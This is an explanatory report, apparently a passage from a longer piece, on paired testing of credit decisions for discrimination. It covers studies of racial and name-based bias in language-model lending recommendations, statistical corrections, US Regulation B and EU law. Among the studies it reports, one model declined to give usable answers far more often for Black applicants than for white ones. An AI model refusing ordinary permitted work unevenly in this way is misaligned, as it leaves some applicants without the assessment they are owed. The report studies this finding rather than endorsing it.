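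GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. For applicants with a credit score of 654, the estimated gaps were 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 47 basis points in interest rates. On a loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

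The 8.5 points are a net effect, so at least 8.5% of the pairs flipped. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers assigned a weak, a middling and a strong score to every application. The figure is therefore an average over an equal mix of the three, not the rate a lender would find among its own applicants. A lender with mostly strong applicants would probably see a smaller gap.

Bowen and colleagues also checked whether repayment data supported the higher rates. They matched 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The records include real credit scores and late payments. Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell 30 days behind. When the prompt omitted race, the model's suggested rates were 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but after adjustment for credit risk the gap was 5.5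 basis points and not statistically significant. When the prompt stated race, the gap was 68 basis points, and a significant part of it remained after the adjustment.

The researchers conclude that the extra charge is hard to reconcile with maximizing profit. Their data fit that conclusion, but the sample contains only approved loans, and finding no significant difference in late payments does not prove that the risks were equal.

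All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied more, partly because one model approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts that described a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts, compared with nearly 100% for white applicants. A tester who discards incomplete pairs would miss this difference, so "no answer" should count as an outcome.

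The prompt also affected the results. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a short prompt with the applicant's race and few financial facts produced different interest rates by race in 51% of cases. The differences were generally smaller and rarer when the prompt included more facts. A changed decision therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, so a lender has to test the prompt it uses.

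### Names carry more than race

A lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in a prompt but may well include a name. When Bowen and colleagues removed the race line and gave applicants names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, the gaps fell to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates.

When a name signals race, the two files differ in more than race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had ten volunteers rate the 30 names in its test. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also judged people with the Black names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings, compared with none for the white names, and took people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95%. They found the Black names less familiar. The researchers did not ask about age, but first names go in and out of fashion, so a name can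 also suggest when someone was born.

Language models make some of the same associations. Two models rated the Hispanic names, and one judged them foreign in 70% of its ratings and the other in 100%. Toles and colleagues also found systematic biases in models' judgments of foreignness for people with non-English names.

If a decision changes when Emily Walsh becomes Lakisha Washington, the name caused the change, but race may not be the reason. A tester can also replace Emily Walsh with another white name. If that changes decisions just as often, the model may be sensitive to any change of name. Comparing Black names that suggest different social classes can help show whether class matters. None of these results would justify the lender's decision, since a name has no obvious place in a credit assessment, but they affect what kind of discrimination the changed decision is evidence of.

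### When identical requests get different answers

Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Even then, small rounding differences on the hardware can change the answer. Morla and colleagues sent the same request three times to a model with its temperature at zero and got two different decisions. Claude Haiku, whose temperature they could not set, gave the same score on only 34.8% of repeated requests.

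Numerical precision can also matter. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), some fairness verdicts on US mortgage data switched between pass and fail when the models' numbers were stored at different precisions. With the groups as originally defined, every switch involved joint applications from two people who differed in the attribute. When only men and women were compared, a small language model's gap in error rates was 2.8 percentage points with 64-bit numbers and 2.0 with 8-bit numbers, and the model passed both times. A tester should at least run both files of a pair on the same setup.

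To separate the effect of the attribute from this noise, the tester needs to resubmit unchanged files. Suppose the model approves an application with probability p as recorded and q at a₀, and the runs are independent. Then:

chance that the recorded and changed files get different decisions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

chance that two runs of the recorded file differ = 2p(1 − p)

chance that two runs of the changed file differ = 2q(1 − q)

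Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the rate for the pair leaves (p − q)². When the attribute has no effect, p equals q, and pairs differ as often as repeats do.

Suppose 9% of pairs differ and 6% of repeats do. Noise alone would produce a 6% flip rate, so the attribute does not decide 9% of the cases. The remaining 3 points are the average squared change in an applicant's chance of approval, (p − q)², which is not the size of the effect. The same 3 points could arise if the decision always reversed for 3% of applicants, changing the average chance of approval by 3 points. They could also arise if the model always refused 27% of applicants as recorded but approved them a third of the time at a₀, changing the average by 9 points. The tester can distinguish these patterns only by running each version of each file several times. Repeating only the recorded files would mislead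 the tester about the 27%, because the model always refuses those files.

Small samples make it harder to tell an effect from noise. In the earlier example, 18 of 200 women's decisions flipped. If a language model had made those decisions and 12 of 200 repeats had also differed, the excess of six could easily be chance. The direction of the flips would be more useful, because noise is as likely to turn an approval into a refusal as the reverse. McNemar's test therefore still works, and 14 flips one way against four the other would be evidence of an effect.

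*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) combines several such methods in a paired test of résumé ranking. It uses McNemar's test and, for scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. It calculates confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data.

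Their example has 90 combinations of measure and résumé version. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 90 tests would produce four or five significant results on average even if there were no real effects. They therefore apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/90, the second with 2 × 0.05/90, and so on. Every result up to the last one that meets its limit counts as significant. One of their borderline findings concerned the neutral baseline, which contained no demographic signal.

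### AgentFairBench's lending test

AgentFairBench applies these ideas to lending, as well as to hiring and medical triage. Morla and colleagues wrote 12 fictional loan applications with details such as the loan's purpose and the applicant's income, debts and credit history, but no demographic information. They made six versions of each by adding a name associated with a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model had to approve or refuse the loan and choose an interest-rate tier from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

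The researchers collected 7,909 decisions across the three fields in June and August 2026 from three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they ran themselves. The lending results are complete only for Haiku and Llama. Each request included one of five instructions, such as deciding directly or reasoning step by step first.

#### Correcting for six versions

An earlier draft of the paper divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the typical difference between two identical requests and got about 2.4. This ratio, which the draft presented as substantial disparity, was almost entirely an artifact of comparing the range of six scores with the difference between two. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gaps are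 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect.

Approvals have the same problem. If a model refuses each version at random 10% of the time, two versions get different decisions 18% of the time, but with six versions, at least one decision differs from the others 47% of the time. The Themis score, which also tries every value, would need a similar correction if the model is noisy.

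The corrected method compares the six-version gap with the gap that repeat noise alone would produce across six draws. A ratio near 1 between the two gaps means noise could explain the six-version gap. A second test shuffles the six group labels within each application 10,000 times and checks whether the real labels produce unusually different group averages. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to this test across all 34 combinations of model, field and instruction.

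#### The credit results

The table shows the corrected ratio for interest-rate tiers, with its 95% interval. The flip rate is the largest share of applications on which any other group's decision differed from the white man's.

| Instruction | Haiku, ratio | Haiku, flip rate | Llama, ratio | Llama, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.85) | 8.3% | Undefined | 0% |
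| Apply the criteria uniformly | 0.71 (0.60 to 0.85) | 16.7% | 0.89 (unreliable) | 0% |
| Reason step by step | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) | 8.3% | Undefined | 8.3% |
| Simulate a panel of two | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.84) | 16.7% | 0.88 (unreliable) | 0% |
| Option to request more information | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.92) | 8.3% | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 8.3% |

None of the ten lending combinations showed a significant difference between groups in the shuffling test. Llama often gave identical answers to repeated requests, which left almost no noise to divide by, so most of its ratios are undefined or unreliable. Its ratio of 2.40 means the six tiers varied more than expected from noise alone, but no group consistently did better or worse.

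All of Haiku's intervals lie below 1, although chance alone should give a ratio of about 1. The noise estimate may therefore be too high for these files, so the ratio could hide a small effect. The shuffling test does not depend on that estimate.

The flip rates look high because there are only 12 applications, so each one accounts for 8.3%. The researchers also chose the cases deliberately instead of sampling real borrowers, so the rates don't measure how many real applicants a lender would treat differently. Haiku approved 93.8% of the applications meant to be borderline, leaving few near its cutoff. Llama approved 56% of them, which makes its lack of consistent differences more informative. An underwriter rated the applications 4.33 out of 5 for realism but 2.92 for the information they provided.

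With 12 applications and three runs of each version, the test has a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of noise in one group's score. For a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the chance is 48%. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 applications with three runs each. Their only significant results were in hiring, where white men scored lowest in four combinations, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

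### Other current models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reused the 12 lending applications with 40 names and five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Approval rates did not differ detectably by group. On a scale from 1 to 5, applications with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with white names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. That would be convincing for a single planned test, but the study ran 36 tests, and none of the results remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

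The researchers also found a mistake in one of their own checks. In a set of reworded hiring prompts, Black names seemed to lower the rating by 0.32 points, but those names had appeared more often on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, the difference nearly disappeared. A paired test avoids this error if every application appears in every version.

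Showing the versions side by side causes another problem. The models always rated identical applications as tied, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a fairness test. They almost never described it that way when applications were shown one at a time, as in a paired test.

Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. Google's Gemma 3 approved both groups at similar rates and with similar confidence. Random variation between runs should have had little effect, because the researchers directly measured how strongly the model favored approval over refusal instead of sampling an answer. Even with similar approval rates, changing the name could have flipped individual decisions in both directions.

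Stating the attributes explicitly produced clearer differences. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The finances stayed the same while the applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants (interval 0.31 to 1.58), and women scored 0.53 points higher than men (0.26 to 0.81). Fourteen of the 18 models rated Black applicants higher than white applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 was among those that rated them lower.

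Since the average rating was 77, differences of this size would change a decision only if the lender's cutoff were very close to 77. Chupilkin also used only one set of finances, so the result may not hold for weaker or stronger applicants.

The direction is the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found in 2024. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a similar change in hiring tests, where the racial gap reversed between older and newer models. But none of these later studies repeats the 2024 experiment with real mortgage files and stated race. The change may come from newer models treating Black borrowers differently, or from differences in the applications and prompts.

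### Coverage when the training data are unknown

An auditor can check coverage in a conventional credit model's training data by counting the records from each group among applicants with similar finances. Developers of commercial language models rarely let outsiders see their training data. Even full access might not help much, because these models learn mostly from general text, which Bowen and colleagues say includes web forums and lending laws. Few such documents pair an applicant's finances with a repayment record, so an auditor would have no obvious way to count, for example, Black applicants with high incomes.

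Auditors can sometimes tell whether a model has seen the test. Morla and colleagues attached a distinctive string of characters, called a canary, to every application in an unpublished version of AgentFairBench. They also published the string on its own, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen some of the project's material, but not necessarily the hidden applications. If a model does not reproduce it, the auditor learns little, because the model could have learned from a paraphrase. The canary does not show which groups the training data cover.

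The auditor controls which cases the test covers. Bowen and colleagues tried both races at every credit score for every application, so no combination is missing from their results. But the auditor cannot tell which answers reflect relevant examples in the training data and which the model extrapolated without them. Rewording the prompt, adding facts or trying other names can show whether a response is stable. A stable response is more likely to recur when the lender uses the model, at least until the developer updates it, but stability does not show that the response has any basis in how borrowers repay.

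To check that, the lender needs enough of its own repayment records for similar applicants from each group, no matter how much text the developer used to train the model.

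## The weight of the test in law and supervision

The same changed decision can be strong evidence for one legal claim and irrelevant to another, because discrimination laws differ in what a claimant must show. US law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. European law similarly separates direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which is disadvantaging a group through a neutral rule without adequate justification.

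| Claim | What a flip contributes | What else the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Shows that the attribute changed this decision | Proof that the lender used this model on a real application, and that no exception applies |
| Intentional use of a proxy (US) | A flip after changing the proxy shows that the model responds to it | Evidence that the lender meant to help or harm a group |
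| Disparate impact (US, where available) | Very little | Outcomes by group, and an answer to any business justification |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Shows worse treatment than an otherwise identical applicant | Agreement that the two situations are comparable, but no proof of intent |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Very little | Evidence of a group disadvantage, and an answer to any justification |

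### Regulation B since July 2026

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, stated from 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, replaced this with a statement that the Act does not provide for such a test. The change took effect on July 21.

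Neutral criteria can still break the law if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of it. The bank in Chockler and Halpern's example, which hid each applicant's sex in the last digit of the salary, would therefore be liable. A lender would probably not be liable if its model inferred applicants' sex from shopping habits without anyone intending it.

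The legal dispute is about whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act and said they depend on whether a law's text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind. The CFPB finds no such language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Opponents reply that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, a phrase they trace to the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that named this case as a guide for courts.

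They also argue that the Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be unnecessary if every violation were intentional. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a lender can violate the Act by accident in other ways, such as failing to send a required notice.

Only one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has directly held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, according to comments that the CFPB summarizes. Two others have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Courts do not have to accept the agency's interpretation, and it is unclear whether they will, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

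### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in Washington, D.C., on May 27, accuses the agency of dismantling fundamental protections. The co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination. The suit also challenges how the CFPB made the rule, including a comment period of only 32 days, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule.

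NCLC also helps represent the plaintiffs in the other case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups brought on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their challenge to the end of disparate-impact liability and to two other parts of the rule. Both cases appeared undecided at the start of December 2026.

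Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, claimants can turn to state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes.

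Those laws face challenges too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the trade group has asked a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. This argument is a problem for some corrections, such as adding $6,000 to every woman's income in the earlier example. But a lender can often narrow a gap without treating the groups differently, for example by dropping a feature that adds little to the prediction.

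### Causation and intent

Where disparate impact claims are unavailable, a claimant needs evidence of disparate treatment, and a flip is unusually direct evidence of it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even before the rule, the CFPB had announced that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". A flip on a real file does not depend on a statistical comparison between different people.

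The new rule probably helps lenders with clean test results more often than it helps applicants. Regulation B already bars lenders from using race or sex as a variable in a credit scoring system, so a lender that complies will pass a paired test on either one and can use that result to answer a claim of disparate treatment. The result is no more informative about proxies than it was before July, but an applicant harmed by an unintended proxy now has fewer ways to challenge the decision.

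A flip shows that the entry caused the change, but not why the model uses the entry. A developer may have chosen to include it, or someone may have left it in by mistake when joining two databases. If the model openly uses sex, the lender may be liable in either case. In a 1978 employment case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the statistics were accurate but still found unlawful discrimination, because the plan treated each woman differently on account of her sex.

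Intent matters more when the claim is about a proxy. Suppose changing a postcode turns a refusal into an approval. The lender may have chosen postcodes to exclude a racial group or because they predicted default, and the test result would be the same either way. An investigator needs the development records to distinguish the two, including what the lender knew about the postcode and which alternatives it rejected. A lender that learns of the problem from a test and keeps using the model will also find it harder to call the effect accidental.

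Testing can create evidence against the lender. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk. Under Regulation B, the results of a voluntary self-test can be privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation. But the privilege is meant for tests that produce new information, such as visits by matched testers, and does not cover the analysis of existing loan files. A paired test shares features with both, since it starts with an existing file and produces a decision that the lender never made.

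### When the law allows a flip

Age is the exception to the ban on using protected attributes in scoring. The CFPB kept the rule that a lender may use age as a predictive factor if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The system must not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older under Regulation B). A value is negative if it is less favorable than the lender's experience justifies, or less favorable than the value given to the most favored younger age group.

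Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 100 points and awards these points for age:

| Age | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 |
| 30 to 44 | 10 |
| 45 to 61 | 20 |
| 62 and over | 10 |

A lender refuses an applicant aged 25 who has 85 points from other features. When the age is changed to 50, the total rises to 105 and the lender approves the loan. This change in the decision is lawful under Regulation B if the system meets the statistical requirements, even though age caused the refusal.

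An applicant aged 70 with the same 85 points scores 95 and is also refused. Changing the age to 50 again produces an approval, but here the flip is evidence of a violation, because the system gives older applicants fewer points than the best-treated younger group. A tester who used 35 as the reference value would have missed the problem, because the score would have stayed at 95. For elderly applicants, the legal definition determines which reference value to use.

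The direction of the change also matters, because Regulation B lets lenders favor elderly applicants. If changing an applicant's age from 70 to 50 turns an approval into a refusal, the rule permits that difference.

The exception also gives data coverage some legal importance. A lender may build its system from several lenders' pooled data, but it must validate the system on its own data when those become available, and revalidate it often enough to keep it statistically sound. An effect of age that the model learned from a handful of borrowers would be hard to defend as statistically sound. A language model that reads applications has presumably not gone through this process, so it would count as a "judgmental" system, which may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness.

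The CFPB notes that disparate treatment can also occur when staff combine a scoring system with their own discretion. If loan officers can override the score, the tester needs to examine the overrides separately, because rerunning the model does not reproduce them.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples described similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

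The department published its findings in March 2021, after analyzing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It found that women and men with similar credit characteristics had received similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. But it criticized the card's customer service and the lack of transparency about decisions.

Spouses may be poor matched pairs because their credit files can differ greatly. One may hold several loans and cards, while the other is only an authorized user on those accounts. A paired test of the wife's application would have kept her credit history and changed only her sex. If, as Goldman Sachs said, it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions, there was no entry for sex to change.

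The department therefore had to compare different people, and that comparison depends on the assumptions about coverage and unrecorded factors discussed earlier. With so many applicants, coverage was probably good for common credit profiles. The comparison also treats a difference in credit histories as a legitimate reason for different limits. Someone who thinks women's shorter histories reflect past unfairness could accept the department's figures and still object to the result.

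### What US lenders test in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. Every interviewee at a covered lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. The interviews took place before the new rule and did not include smaller lenders or state regulators.

Lenders mostly look for disparate treatment by reviewing a model's inputs. They remove protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and check for features that correlate strongly with a protected group. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables that are banned, need more analysis or are acceptable. None of the procedures the interviewees described in detail involves rerunning an application with a different protected attribute. Leaving out that step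 makes sense for a model without such a field, although rerunning the full system could show what a list of variables does not, as with the altered salaries.

Lenders also compare outcomes between groups for higher-risk models, such as those that set prices or decide approvals. They compare approval rates or divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. One lender compares predicted default rates with each group's past default rates and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the existing gap. That check cannot detect a problem in the repayment records, such as the unequal phone calls in the earlier example.

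If the gap is large, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model. The most common method is to remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. An engineer called this an old-school method "that doesn't work anymore", which makes sense when several features carry the same information about group membership. Some lenders train thousands of models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original. Others accept no loss of performance.

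Because they fear disparate-treatment claims, many lenders keep data on race and sex from the people who build models, and sometimes keep the test results from them too. One engineer described developers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

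The interviewees said that regular examinations motivated this work more than the risk of lawsuits. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". If they are right, the federal retreat from disparate impact could reduce testing even where state law still allows claims.

### Race inferred from surname and address

Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely have applicants' own statements of their race. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a surname with a place of residence. If r is a racial group, s a surname and g a small geographic area, the estimate is:

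P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

As a simplified example with two groups, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with this surname lives in an area home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 4)/(0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%. If the applicant moved to an area where these shares were reversed, the estimate would fall to 14%.

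The formula assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname gives no further information about where they live. Even when this holds, the labels contain errors. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. If 30% of the people it labels Black are white, and 5% of those it labels white are Black, the measured refusal rates are 17% and 10.5%. The measured gap is 6.5 percentage points instead of 10.

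This calculation assumes that the lender treats mislabeled applicants like other members of their true group. But the method is most likely to miss Black applicants who live in mostly white areas, and they may have higher incomes than other Black applicants. The people labeled Black would then have weaker finances than Black applicants as a whole, which could make the measured gap too wide.

Inferred race is of little use in a paired test of a model that does not use race as an input. It can help estimate how many members of each group are in the training data, but errors in the inference carry over to the count. In an area where nearly everyone is white, BISG may label every applicant white, so the count would show no Black applicants even when the data include several.

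Black and colleagues also found that because regulators accept the method, lenders have a reason not to collect self-reported race, even where the law lets them ask for it. No method is as well established for characteristics such as disability, and an engineer said firms mostly test for race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that.

### Direct discrimination in Europe

EU directives prohibit discrimination by race or ethnic origin, and by sex, in access to services such as credit. Direct discrimination occurs when a person is treated less favorably on one of these grounds than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, which is what a paired test constructs. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to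 prove there was none.

Accurate statistics are not a general defense against a claim of discrimination. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums where the data showed different risks. EU law has been less complete on age discrimination in credit, because the main directive on age discrimination covers employment. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, prohibits discrimination in the conditions for obtaining credit on a much wider range of grounds, including age. It still permits different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

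A Finnish case shows how much weight a flip can carry. In 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments. The company relied on a score based on his sex, age, first language and place of residence, and had not looked into his income or finances. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers.

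Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided the case in March 2018. It found that the applicant would have received the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. Either change alone would have reversed the decision, so a test on either attribute would have detected the reversal. The tribunal ruled that the company had discriminated against him, prohibited it from continuing the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

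The company had defended its scores with payment statistics for each group. Those statistics may have been correct, but they described other people, and the tribunal expected the lender to assess the applicant's own creditworthiness. The case was easier than most because the score used the protected attributes openly. If the company had dropped sex and language but kept his place of residence, a paired test on either dropped attribute would have shown no effect on the score. The applicant would then have had to claim indirect discrimination, with evidence about how the residence score affected a protected group.

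### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The developer of such a system, which may be the lender, must meet the data requirements in Article 10.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Lenders therefore cannot rely on the date in the Act's original text to determine when they must comply.

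Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the particular geographic, contextual, behavioral or functional setting where it will be used. A model trained on borrowers in Stockholm might therefore need more data before a lender could use it in rural Finland.

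This resembles positivity, but neither condition guarantees the other. Positivity concerns regions of the feature space, which are geographic only if place is one of the features. Representative data reproduce the composition of the population, including its gaps. If nobody in a minority group has a high income, even a perfectly representative dataset has no high-income members of that group.

A representative sample can cover a small group poorly. Suppose a lender's 10,000 potential applicants include 1,000 rural ones, of whom 20 speak a minority language. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about two of those 20. Positivity holds in the population, but two records are too few to learn from. The developer could include all 20, which would improve coverage but make the sample less representative unless it were reweighted.

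Another part of Article 10 comes closer to a coverage check, because it requires developers to identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance and work out how to address them. It also requires them to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But the article sets no minimum number of records per group, and a dataset that met every requirement could still omit a factor that makes applicants from different groups incomparable.

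Article 10 allows developers, as an exception and under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Such data could give European developers a better basis for testing than inferred race, if applicants are willing to disclose it.

### The French supervisor's discussion paper

*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, July 2026) sets out how lenders might meet these duties. It is a discussion paper by three ACPR officials and does not represent the authority's official position. They describe leaving out sensitive variables as a largely obsolete safeguard, for much the same reason as Gillis.

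They prefer to compare groups, partly because treating comparable individuals alike is difficult to put into practice. But a lender that compares groups has to choose between equal approval rates, equal error rates and equally reliable predictions, because it generally can't achieve all of these when risk differs between groups. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another would default. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 90% of one and 80% of the other. Chhun and colleagues want lenders to make such choices explicit and to involve senior management instead of leaving them to the modeling team. They also recommend reporting the uncertainty around each measure.

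In workshops that ACPR held in 2025, banks and insurers asked public authorities for clearer guidance. Many of the US interviewees wanted the same, and some hoped for a specific figure for how much performance a lender should give up. A fixed figure would make examinations more consistent, but Black and colleagues found that some lenders had used the lack of detailed rules to try better methods.

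### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a paired test only if the report describes exactly what the tester ran. The example below is for an invented US lender whose model uses age and, among younger applicants, treats those around 50 best.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with the cutoff in use on September 30, 2026 |
| Applications | All 1,500 from people aged 62 or over in the third quarter |
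| Reference value | Age 50, with no other field changed |
| Pairs run | 1,200, after setting aside 300 with credit histories too long for a 50-year-old |
| Well-covered regions | 1,050 pairs, with at least 30 training records from each age group |
| Poorly covered regions | 150 pairs |
| Refusals that became approvals | 21 in well-covered regions, 9 in poorly covered ones |
| Approvals that became refusals | 6 in well-covered regions, 4 in poorly covered ones |

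The overall flip rate is 40 in 1,200, or 3.3%, but the legal risk lies mainly in the 30 refusals that became approvals, because a lender is allowed to favor older applicants. The flip rate is 2.6% in the well-covered regions and 8.7% in the others. The 300 excluded applications come from the people with the longest credit histories, so the lender cannot assume that the model treats them like the rest and should use another method to examine how the model scores their ages.

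The report should also list the claims that the test does not support. These results do not show that the lender intended to disadvantage older people, or that the model's use of age matches how older people repay. They do not rule out proxies for race or sex, and they do not cover decisions in which a loan officer overrode the score.
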